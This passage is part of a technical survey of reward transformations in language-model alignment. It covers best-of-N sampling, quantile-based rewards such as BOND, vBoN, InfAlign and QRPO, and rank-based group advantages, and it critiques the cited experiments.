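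With right-or-wrong rewards, best-of-N is exactly the exponentially reweighted policy for some β. Both policies keep the relative probabilities within the correct answers and within the wrong ones, so they can differ only in success rate, and β can be chosen to make their success rates equal.

If rewards are Gaussian, best-of-N can be compared with reweighting by exp(r/β) at any N. When the reference model's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reweighting shifts the whole distribution up by σ²/β, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain at divergence K is therefore σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that no policy can exceed this gain when the responses' true rewards are modeled as independent Gaussian draws.

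| N | Best-of-N gain | Highest gain at the same KL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 92% |
| 64 | 2.34σ | 2.52σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 94% |

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that best-of-N and the exponentially reweighted policy are asymptotically equivalent when the reference model draws each of m tokens independently from the same fixed distribution and the reward is a sum of bounded per-token scores. They set N = exp(mδ) for a constant δ and cap the reweighted policy's KL divergence from the reference model at mδ. As m grows, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reweighted policy, divided by m, tends to zero.

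The proof works because the reward depends only on how often each token appears. A sample of exp(mδ) draws should include token frequencies whose probability is about exp(−mδ). The ones with the highest reward are the frequencies that the reweighted policy typically produces.

The conditions are far from practice, where tokens depend on one another and learned reward models do not add up per-token scores. N must also grow exponentially with length, so at δ = 0.1 a response of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples. Dividing the divergence by m also matters, because the total need not vanish. In the Gaussian example, the divergence of best-of-N from the reweighted policy is 0.44 at N = 64 and 0.67 at N = 1,000, and it keeps rising slowly because best-of-N rewards cluster more tightly.

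Yang and colleagues also compared the policies numerically, using random distributions to define the reference model and the reward. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the policies stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5. These figures depend on the distribution of the random rewards. For instance, if each reward is the logarithm of a uniform draw, exp(r/β) is a power of F(r), and the two policies coincide exactly when β = 1/(N − 1).

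### How the tail sets the return to more samples

The best of N sampled responses has a reward of roughly Q(1 − 1/N), the level that one response in N exceeds. The benefit of more samples therefore depends on how quickly Q(u) rises as u approaches 1.

For a Gaussian, the probability of landing more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as exp(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives z ≈ √(2 log N), so the expected maximum of N samples is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). The approximation is loose at practical sample sizes. At N = 64 it gives 2.88σ above the mean, while the true expectation is 2.34σ. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) includes the next term, which subtracts σ(log log N + log 4π)/(2√(2 log N)). This puts the centre of the maximum's distribution at 2.20σ, and the expected maximum is somewhat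 higher because the distribution is skewed upwards.

Increasing N brings quickly diminishing returns. If rewards are Gaussian, a response at least two standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 44 draws. Reaching three takes about 741 draws, 17 times as many, and reaching four takes about 31,600, another 43 times as many. More generally, for scores with Gaussian errors of variance σ², raising a top score of a by one unit multiplies the required N by roughly exp(a/σ²) (*Whether or Where?*, 2026).

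How fast the expected maximum reward grows with N depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. If the tail probability falls exponentially, each doubling of N adds about the same amount to the expected maximum. If it falls as a power of the reward, r⁻ᵃ with a > 1, the expected maximum grows about as N^(1/a), so when a = 2, quadrupling N roughly doubles it. If rewards are bounded, the expected maximum approaches their upper limit. For rewards uniform between 0 and 1, it is 1/(N + 1) below that limit.

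Yano and colleagues use the corresponding classification from extreme value theory, where the rescaled maximum tends to a Gumbel distribution for light tails such as the Gaussian, a Fréchet distribution for heavy tails and a Weibull distribution for bounded tails. All these rates describe the score of the selected response. Its true quality can still fall as N grows if scores vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones.

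### Measurements of reward tails

Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examined the tails of reward-model scores directly in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to generate partial answers to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. For each of two partial answers, they sampled 5,000 completions and scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2.

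A Gaussian fitted to all the scores gave R² values of 0.985 and 0.971, where 1 would mean that the observed and predicted quantiles lie on a straight line. A truncated Gaussian fitted only to the top 20% gave 0.996 and 0.999. For nine more partial answers to AIME questions, histograms were compared with fitted curves by eye. The lower parts of these distributions were often skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% followed the Gaussian curve each time.

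The evidence for the Gaussian fit is good for moderate N but limited for large N. About 50 of 5,000 samples lie above the 99th percentile, the region that matters most at N = 64, but only about five lie in the top 0.1%, which matters most at N = 1,000. The published fits do not compare the Gaussian with any other tail shape. They also describe completions of a fixed opening, whereas a prompt's full reward distribution mixes many openings, and a mixture of Gaussians with different means and spreads is generally not Gaussian.

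Li and colleagues fit the tail's μ and σ to a small sample, then use the fit to predict the expected maximum for a much larger N. Their search method generates several openings, samples a few completions of each, and spends the remaining budget on the opening with the highest predicted maximum. With 500 samples per problem, the best scores on the 30 AIME 2024 problems totaled 91.2, compared with 61.5 when they chose the opening by its mean reward. This supports judging openings by their upper tail, though a different tail model might have worked as well.

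Aouad and colleagues provide indirect evidence from more varied prompts, including code and mathematics. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, in place of human judges, to compare the responses in pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on these comparisons and optimised against them. The gain in the large model's reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with R² between 97% and 99%. Selecting among Gaussian draws would produce the same pattern, but a curve averaged over many prompts can follow it even when the reward distributions for individual prompts have tails of different shapes.

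## Using a response's quantile under the reference model as its reward

Best-of-N selection uses only the rank of each reward, and it has to sample and rank responses again for every prompt a user sends. A developer can instead train the model using each response's quantile under the reference model as its reward. This quantile is the share of reference responses that score no higher. The CDF of the reference model's rewards is fixed before training starts, so training still maximizes an average reward, as usual.

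### From reward to quantile

For each training prompt, the developer samples K responses from the reference model and scores them with the reward model. The estimated quantile of a new response with reward r is the fraction of those K scores that are at or below r. This fraction replaces r as the reward, and the rest of RLHF, including the KL penalty, is unchanged.

Suppose ten reference responses to a prompt score −1.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0. A new response that scores 0.95 scores higher than seven of them, so its quantile is 0.7. Responses that score 1.2 and 3.9 both get 0.9, because both fall between the ninth and tenth reference scores. Changing the top score from 4.0 to 40, or the bottom one from −1.2 to −12, would not change these quantiles. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards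 leaves the quantiles unchanged.

As in the previous section, the average quantile is the policy's win rate against the reference model, but here ties count as wins. When rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt and reward model. The methods below all rely on this uniformity, which also means that a given β has the same effect on every prompt.

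### The logarithm of the quantile leads to best-of-N

Taking the logarithm of the quantile as the reward gives an exact link to best-of-N. Two papers derived it in 2024: Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, and Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. The objective is E[log F(r)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where F is the reference model's CDF. The general solution reweights the reference model by exp(log F/β), which is F raised to the power 1/β. Because F is uniform under the reference model, the normalising constant is

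∫₀¹ u^(1/β) du = β/(1 + β).

Dividing by it gives the optimal policy

π*(y|x) = (1/β + 1) · F(r(x, y))^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x).

This is the best-of-N density from the previous section, with N = 1/β + 1. A coefficient of β = 1 gives best-of-two, and β = 0.1 gives best-of-11. N need not be a whole number. For example, β = 0.4 gives N = 3.5, which best-of-N sampling cannot produce directly.

With a logarithmic reward, halving the quantile always lowers the reward by log 2. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore lowers it as much as a fall from 1.0 to 0.5, whereas with the plain quantile the second fall lowers it 50 times as much as the first. Sessa and colleagues describe the logarithm as discouraging bad responses more than it encourages good ones. The difference between the optimal policies for the two rewards shrinks as β shrinks, just as the gap between best-of-N and the policy with the highest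 win rate shrinks as N grows. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies have win rates of 90.0% for the plain reward and 91.7% for the logarithmic one. At β = 0.01, both have win rates of 99.0%.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Variational best-of-N (vBoN), the method of Amini and colleagues, trains the policy by minimising its KL divergence from best-of-N. This is called the backward KL, and it averages log(π/π_N) over the policy's own responses. For continuous rewards, substituting the best-of-N density gives

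KL(π ‖ π_N) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (N − 1) · E[log F(r)] − log N.

Minimising this is equivalent to solving the log-quantile problem with its objective multiplied by N − 1. Amini and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for discrete responses. In training, N only sets the strength of the penalty, so raising N from 10 to 100 requires no further sampling. The extra computation comes from estimating F, which Amini and colleagues do once per prompt before training.

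Amini and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive movie reviews, using the output of a sentiment classifier as the reward. They trained many models at different penalty strengths and identified those that no other model beat on both KL divergence and quality. vBoN produced half of these models, whether quality was measured by win rate or average reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, produced 42% by win rate and 10% by average reward. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm applied to the raw reward, produced 4% by win rate and 33% by average reward.

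In a second experiment, Pythia-2.8B summarised Reddit posts, with one learned reward model for training and a larger one for evaluation. With N set to 100, vBoN clearly beat PPO when the models sampled at low temperature, which favours their most likely words. At higher temperatures, the two scored about the same. Best-of-100 itself scored higher than both.

A known weakness of the backward KL is that it penalises a policy for producing responses that best-of-N would rarely return, but hardly penalises it for omitting responses that best-of-N would return often, so the policy can collapse onto a few of them. The forward KL, KL(π_N ‖ π), averages over best-of-N's responses. Minimising it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on selected responses, and tends to spread the policy's probability too widely. BOND (best-of-N distillation) minimises a weighted sum of the two. Sessa and colleagues tested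 it on news summarisation with a T5 model and N = 8, estimating each quantile from 16 reference samples. Weighting the two equally brought the policy close to best-of-N by both KL divergences. It also raised the reward quantiles about as much as the backward KL alone, and more than the forward KL alone.

The forward term needs N samples for every training example, which takes a lot of compute when N is large. BOND avoids this by repeatedly imitating best-of-two. The best of two draws from a best-of-two policy is the best of four draws from the original, so ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, imitates best-of-two of an "anchor" model whose weights are a moving average of the policy's own. For each prompt, it draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor. It fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor response, and gives the policy's response a reward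 of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and zero otherwise.

The constant makes the crude reward match its target on average at the median. A median response loses to both anchors a quarter of the time, and a quarter of −log 16 is log 0.5. The match is looser at other quantiles. The average reward at quantile u is −(1 − u)² log 16, which is −0.03 at u = 0.9, where the target is −0.11. This term therefore does little to separate good responses from excellent ones, so the fine-tuning term has to do that.

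On Gemma 7B with a learned reward model, J-BOND reached higher rewards than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at the same KL divergence. The comparison covered four penalty strengths. Google DeepMind also used J-BOND for its Gemma 1.1 open models. These results are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-2, T5, Pythia and Gemma 1.1 are several generations old.

### Choosing the transformation to suit the selection step

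A model trained to imitate best-of-N is meant to answer with a single sample. If the developer will also run best-of-N on the trained model, a different policy does better. For example, if both the trained and the reference model draw four responses and return their best, a policy that exactly imitates best-of-four returns the best of 16 reference draws. It beats the reference model's best of four 80% of the time, the same as its win rate with single samples. Another policy puts 43% of its probability on the reference model's top 5% of responses and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions. It has the same KL divergence from the reference model, 0.64, and wins only 69% of single-sample comparisons, but it wins 87% when each model draws four responses.

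Balashankar and colleagues call this quantity the inference-time win rate, and InfAlign is their framework for maximising it under a KL penalty. They show that for any selection procedure the optimum is still an ordinary RLHF solution for some transformed reward. For best-of-N the transformation of the quantile u is, up to a constant,

Φ(u) = N² ∫₀ᵘ G(v)ᴺ⁻¹ vᴺ⁻¹ dv,

where G(v) is the probability that the trained policy's response has a reference quantile of at most v. This is the effective reward for best-of-N derived earlier, applied to a reward equal to the chance of beating the reference model's own best of N. G depends on the trained policy, so the exact solution is a fixed point. It combines a fixed CDF with a weighting of the policy's own quantiles.

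Solving for the fixed point with a full language model is impractical. But since the quantiles are uniformly distributed for every prompt and reward model, the win rate and the KL divergence depend only on the transformation, β and the selection procedure. Balashankar and colleagues therefore compare transformations numerically, without training a model. For best-of-four, exp(10u) is close to optimal, while the plain quantile u and its logarithm fall short. For worst-of-four, where an attacker keeps the most harmful of four responses, −exp(−10u) is nearly optimal. About 63% of the total increase in exp(10u) occurs over the top tenth of quantiles, and the same share of the increase in −exp(−10u) occurs over the bottom tenth.

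The training method estimates each quantile from K = 100 reference responses, applies the chosen exponential and then runs PPO. Balashankar and colleagues tested it on PaLM-2 S with learned reward models, using Reddit summaries and dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with PPO on the raw reward, BOND, BoNBoN (the best-of-N imitation method of Gui and colleagues) and IPO, a preference method that also targets the win rate.

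| Task | Measure | Transformation | Result against the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-four win rate | exp(10u) | up to 3% higher |
| Summarisation | Best-of-four win rate | exp(10u) | up to 8% higher |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-four win rate | −exp(−10u) | up to 5% higher |

These are the largest gaps over a range of KL divergences. The plain quantile, tested on single samples, also gave better trade-offs than the baselines on the two dialogue tasks and matched them on summarisation. On the helpfulness task, exp(5u) and exp(10u) both beat the baselines at N = 2, 4 and 32, so a developer doesn't need to know N exactly. A larger reward model, PaLM-2 M, judged every comparison. PaLM-2 dates from 2023, and the reward model agrees with human preferences about 77% of the time.

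### Regression on single responses

The optimal policy of ordinary RLHF also supplies a numerical target for each response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

A developer who knew the normalising constant Z(x) could adjust the policy by regression until the two sides matched on every response in a dataset. But Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, and rare high rewards dominate it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that for Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt. Methods such as DPO and REBEL avoid estimating Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which makes it cancel. DPO fits which response was better, and REBEL fits the difference between their rewards.

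Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) uses the quantile as the reward instead. Its distribution under the reference model is uniform, so the constant is the same for every prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss needs only one response at a time, with its estimated quantile:

L = E[(F(r(x, y)) − β log Z − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²].

The responses can come from any source, including old datasets and other models, and training involves no sampling from the current policy.

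At the start of training the log-ratio is zero, so a response gains probability only if its quantile exceeds β log Z. That threshold is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. In one preference dataset, the better response of each pair had an average quantile of 0.91 and the worse one 0.45. As expected from these thresholds, the better responses gained probability and the worse ones lost it at β = 0.1, while both lost probability at β of 0.01 or less. The best chat results still came at β = 0.0003. There the model improves by lowering the probability of weaker responses more than that of stronger ones, and the lost probability moves to responses outside the dataset, which the loss does not directly control. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre report that such runs improved fast and later degraded sharply.

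The number of reference samples QRPO needs depends on where the training responses come from. When the reference model generated them, performance rose steadily with the number of samples. When a stronger model generated them, one or three samples were enough, because most of the responses score higher than nearly everything the reference model produces and more samples hardly change their estimated quantiles.

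The chat experiments used two base models, two datasets and a learned reward model called ArmoRM. Every algorithm had the same tuning budget of 225 trained models. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. SimPO is a preference method that normalises for length.

| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
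| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO leads by one to three points on Llama and is level with the best baseline on Mistral. The paper also claims that QRPO has less length bias than DPO and SimPO, because length correlates more weakly with the reward implied by the policy. But Llama trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons before the length correction, 16 points more than after it, so its answers there were probably long and the reduction in length bias may be limited.

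On LeetCode programming problems, the reward was verifiable because it was the share of test cases a solution passes. Llama 8B started at an average pass rate of 20.9%. QRPO raised it to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO to 22.3%. QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is modest next to the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre attribute the gain to QRPO's use of absolute rewards, but a quantile retains only a pass rate's rank among the reference model's solutions. REBEL, which does retain the differences between pass rates, scored below DPO.

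The paper leaves a comparison with BOND and vBoN for later work. In theory, the methods have similar targets at small β. In preliminary runs, using the logarithm of the quantile as the reward did slightly worse than using the quantile itself.

### Estimation error near the top

An estimate of a response's quantile F from K samples has a standard deviation of √(F(1 − F)/K). At K = 100 this is 0.05 for a median response and 0.01 for one at the 99th percentile, where it is as large as the gap between the response's quantile and 1. A response at the 99th percentile has a 37% chance of outscoring all 100 samples, in which case it gets an estimate of 1, the same as the best possible response.

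The effect of errors in the estimated quantile depends on the transformation applied to it. QRPO's target is linear in the estimate, and minimising squared error fits the average target. Noise therefore raises the loss without changing the solution that minimises it, as long as the network does not memorise the errors of individual responses. This helps to explain why one reference sample can be enough, even though the estimate is then always 0 or 1. The same reasoning does not apply to a logarithmic transformation. With one sample, the logarithm of the estimate would be zero or minus infinity, so J-BOND uses a substitute. For the summarisation task, Amini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to estimates from 200 samples.

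Imitating best-of-N with a large N also magnifies errors in the estimated quantile, because the weight on a response is proportional to Fᴺ⁻¹, where F is its quantile. With N = 64 and a true quantile of 0.98, this factor is 0.28. If one reference sample in 100 falls on the wrong side of the response, so that the estimate is 0.97 or 0.99, the factor becomes 0.15 or 0.53.

Amini and colleagues checked their estimates with a statistical test that measures the widest gap between two CDFs. With 250 samples per prompt, the test found no difference from the 600-sample estimate on any of 5,000 prompts. At those sample sizes, however, the test detects only gaps larger than about 0.10, so it provides little assurance about the top few per cent. In a practical check with N = 10, reward and win rate generally rose with the number of samples, though 32 samples were already competitive.

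Training makes the problem worse, since the policy moves towards the region that the reference samples cover least. A response from a best-of-N policy outscores all K reference samples with probability N/(N + K), because the highest of N + K draws is equally likely to be any of them. With K = 100 and β = 0.01, N is 101, so about half of the policy's responses have an estimated quantile of 1 and receive the same reward.

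BOND and QRPO offer the same remedy, replacing the reference model with the improved policy and estimating the quantiles again. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre show that n rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/n, but they assume the reward stays the same between rounds. Re-estimating the quantiles changes the reward, and the effect compounds faster. With the log quantile as the reward, one round at β = 0.1 gives best-of-11 and two rounds give best-of-121, which is equivalent to one round with β divided by 12 instead of 2.

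### Ties

The papers count ties differently. QRPO and BOND's estimator count a tied reference response as a win for the new response, vBoN does not, and InfAlign counts it as half a win. The choice hardly matters for finely graded scores, but it can decide whether training works when the reward only marks answers right or wrong. An example is a question that the reference model answers correctly 5% of the time, with the plain quantile as the reward and β = 0.1.

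| A tie counts as | Quantile of a wrong answer | Quantile of a correct answer | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a win | 0.95 | 1 | 8% |
| half a win | 0.475 | 0.975 | 89% |
| a loss | 0 | 0.95 | 99.9% |

If the reference model succeeds with probability p, the gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer is p under the first rule, one half under the second and 1 − p under the third. The first rule therefore gives the largest gap on questions the model usually answers correctly, and the third on those it usually gets wrong. Under the second rule, which counts ties as half-wins, the quantile is half the original reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The transformation then discards nothing from the original reward, and training is the same as ordinary RLHF with β doubled.

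Ties also invalidate QRPO's constant, which assumes continuous rewards. If 80% of reference solutions fail every test and the rest pass them all, a failed solution has a quantile of 0.8. With β = 0.1, the constant sets the threshold at 0.77, so the loss would raise the probability of failed solutions. A constant computed from the two-valued distribution raises the threshold to 0.88, and the loss then correctly lowers their probability. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre give this discrete formula and recommend it for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, but they treated the LeetCode pass rate as continuous.

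### The cost of discarding magnitudes

A quantile gap of 0.4 can separate a poor answer from an excellent one, or it can separate two answers that no reader could tell apart. Suppose reference rewards are Gaussian on two prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. A best-of-four policy has a KL divergence of 0.64 on each prompt and raises the mean reward by 1.03 on the first and 0.10 on the second, an average of 0.57. Ordinary RLHF with the same average divergence raises the reward by an average of 0.80, because nearly all of its divergence is on the first prompt (1.26, against 0.01 on the second), where there is more reward to gain.

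The reported win rate is 80% on both prompts, so it does not reflect this difference. If the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how people judge, they would prefer the selected response to a fresh one about 69% of the time on the first prompt and 53% on the second.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defends the CDF transformation by arguing that learned rewards are not comparable across prompts. That is true of the scores' levels, but preference training does determine the differences between scores for the same prompt, and the transformation removes these. Whether that is wise depends on how far the developer trusts large gaps in the reward model's scores. In the earlier example, the quantile limits the damage if the score of 4.0 is an error, but it also ignores most of the improvement if the response really is that much better. For rewards that are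 comparable across prompts, such as accuracy in mathematics or coding, the paper notes that the raw reward optimises mean accuracy, while the CDF version optimises performance relative to each prompt's usual level.

QRPO lets a developer apply an increasing function to the quantile, such as one that gives the rewards a Gaussian shape. This restores a spread of magnitudes, but the developer chooses that spread, and it is the same for every prompt. The only function that restores the gaps between the original rewards is the prompt's own quantile function, which turns the quantile back into the original reward and makes Z(x) intractable again.

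The experiments do not settle how much it matters that quantiles discard reward magnitudes. InfAlign makes the right comparison, PPO with and without the transformation, but its main results are win rates, which also ignore magnitudes. QRPO beat REBEL, which retains reward differences, in all four chat settings and on LeetCode, but the two algorithms also differ in whether they learn from single responses or pairs. The movie-review experiment bears on the question more directly because it also measured average reward. Half of its best models came from vBoN, which does not use magnitudes, but the reward was confined between 0 and 1, which leaves little room for the large gaps that a quantile would miss.

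## Ranks within a sampled group and the inverse normal CDF

Estimating a response's quantile under the reference model takes extra samples for every training prompt. Many training algorithms already draw a group of responses to each prompt at every step, and ranking them takes almost no extra compute. These ranks compare each response with others from the current policy rather than the reference model, which changes the training objective.

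### From standardised rewards to Gaussian ranks

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples N responses to a prompt and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

where both statistics come from the group's N rewards. The advantage multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, so training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The group mean replaces the separate network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts with wide and narrow reward ranges on one scale.

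A single extreme reward can distort the advantages of the whole group. Suppose eight responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and the reward model instead gives the best one 6.0. The mean rises from 0.7 to 1.3, above all seven other scores. The responses that scored 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 now have negative advantages instead of positive ones. After dividing by the group's standard deviation, the gap in advantage between the second-best response and the worst shrinks from 2.56 to 0.45.

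*OpenVLThinkerV2* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standardisation with Gaussian GRPO, which ranks the N rewards from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), sets p = (rank − 0.5)/N, and uses z(p) as the advantage, where z is the inverse CDF of the standard normal distribution. Subtracting 0.5 keeps p away from 0 and 1, where z is infinite. The paper applies the formula to "the rewards of a task", which are assumed to be the rewards of one group in the examples here.

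| Reward | p | GRPO | GRPO if the top reward is 6.0 | Gaussian GRPO, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (or 6.0) | 0.9375 | 1.60 | 2.62 | 1.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.8125 | 0.96 | −0.17 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.6875 | 0.64 | −0.22 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.5625 | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.4375 | −0.32 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.64 | −0.45 | −0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.1875 | −0.96 | −0.50 | −0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.0625 | −1.60 | −0.61 | −1.53 |

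The last column depends only on the order of the rewards. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same transformation and calculates how large an advantage can get. With N = 8, the limit is 1.53 for Gaussian ranks and 2.65 for GRPO. With N = 256, the limits are 2.89 and 15.97. GRPO reaches its limit when all the rewards but one are equal.

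### Right-or-wrong rewards

Answers with identical rewards should get identical advantages, so Hu and colleagues average the normal quantiles across tied ranks. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets (1.53 + 0.89)/2 = 1.21 and each wrong one gets −0.40. GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58, which are the same numbers multiplied by 1.43.

The two methods' advantages are proportional in every group with two reward levels, because each method produces two values that sum to zero over the group. With right-or-wrong rewards, Gaussian GRPO is therefore ordinary GRPO with a different weight on each group. In groups of eight, its advantages are 58% of GRPO's when one answer is correct and 77% when four are. The method caps outliers, including a lone correct answer to a hard question, whose high reward is not an error if the checker is reliable.

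Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, consider right-or-wrong rewards and show that if a response's advantage depends only on whether it is correct and how many others in its group are correct, the average update is the gradient of an objective that depends only on the success probability. For GRPO with large groups, this objective is close to the arcsine of the square root of that probability. Their formula implies that, with groups of eight, GRPO gives a small rise in success probability 43% more weight on a question the model almost always fails than on one it answers correctly half the time. Under Gaussian GRPO the difference is 12%, so the objective is closer to the plain success rate.

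Chen and colleagues describe two inconsistent ways of handling ties. In their method section, they average the quantiles of tied answers, as Hu and colleagues do, but in their result for binary rewards, they average the ranks and then take one quantile. With two correct answers out of eight, averaging the ranks gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.15 and each incorrect answer −0.32, so the group's advantages no longer sum to zero. They present this as a tradeoff for capping outliers, but averaging the quantiles keeps the same cap and a sum of zero.

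Both papers also aim to give different tasks equal influence on training. Chen and colleagues prove that the advantages follow a standard normal distribution for every task, but the proof assumes continuous rewards and uses the true CDF. In groups of eight, the mean squared advantage is 0.85 without ties. With right-or-wrong rewards and tied quantiles averaged, it is between 0.34 and 0.59. Standardised advantages have a mean square of 1 in both cases. At this group size, Gaussian ranks therefore give more influence to tasks with finely graded rewards.

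### Results with verifiable rewards

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B, an open model that takes images and text as input, on a mixture of visual tasks. The rewards were verifiable, ranging from right-or-wrong marks in mathematics to the overlap between predicted and true boxes in object location. Their final model beat GRPO on all 18 benchmarks with the same data and computing resources. But it also used extra terms that control response length and randomness, so it is fairer to compare GRPO with the version that changes only the advantage. The GRPO column in the table below averages the published scores on individual benchmarks.

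| Task category | Before training | GRPO | Gaussian GRPO alone | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 71.3 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| Mathematics | 59.2 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Charts | 69.9 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| Locating objects | 87.1 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| Documents | 86.8 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 60.9 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.6 |

Gaussian ranks alone add 0.8 points on average, but the scores have no error bars. Gaussian ranks do slightly worse in mathematics, the category that Hu and colleagues associate with right-or-wrong rewards.

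Chen and colleagues started from the same model and trained it on visual questions that a smaller model had failed four times. Their method, TACE, uses Gaussian ranks and also gives some tokens in a response more weight than others. The effects of these two changes can be measured separately on three visual reasoning benchmarks.

| Advantage | Token weights | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
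| Standardised (GRPO) | Equal | 65.1 | 76.2 | 48.8 |
| Standardised | Adjusted | 64.2 | 76.2 | 50.5 |
| Gaussian ranks | Equal | 65.3 | 77.6 | 52.8 |
| Gaussian ranks | Adjusted | 68.7 | 80.6 | 56.6 |

Using ranks alone improves on GRPO by 0.2 to 3.9 points, but Chen and colleagues took the GRPO scores from another paper instead of rerunning GRPO themselves. In a separate set of short runs, changing only the random seed moved accuracy on a small test set by up to 4.2 points. On two further benchmarks, the full method scored below the untrained model, with 45.6 against 54.1 on WeMath and 18.9 against 19.8 on ZeroBench. The main ablation omits these two benchmarks, so it does not show which change lowered the scores.

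### Evenly spaced ranks with learned rewards

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks for summarisation, chat and instruction following, where a learned reward model supplies the scores. Its method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, gives the best response in a group an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. In a group of eight, neighbouring advantages are 0.57 apart, while Gaussian ranks put 0.65 between the top two and 0.31 between the middle two.

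The argument for ranks is that reward models learn from pairwise choices, so their ordering of two responses should be more reliable than the size of the gap. But GOPO separates two neighbouring responses by the same amount whether their scores differ by 0.1 or by 3. At a difference of 0.1, a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model would choose the higher-scoring response only 52% of the time. Ranks also don't correct errors in the order itself, which mislead GRPO too, as *GRRM* (2026) points out. *HumorGen* (2026) and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which both include rank-based advantages as alternatives, object that ranks discard useful information about the size of differences.

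Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 judged pairs of outputs from the two methods after equal numbers of training steps. The table gives GOPO's win rate, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

| Model | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, last checkpoint | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
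| 1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| 8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

GOPO won slightly more often than it lost, most clearly on summaries from the 8B model. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the training steps, and its outputs at that point were about as good as those of the final GRPO model. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, it reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

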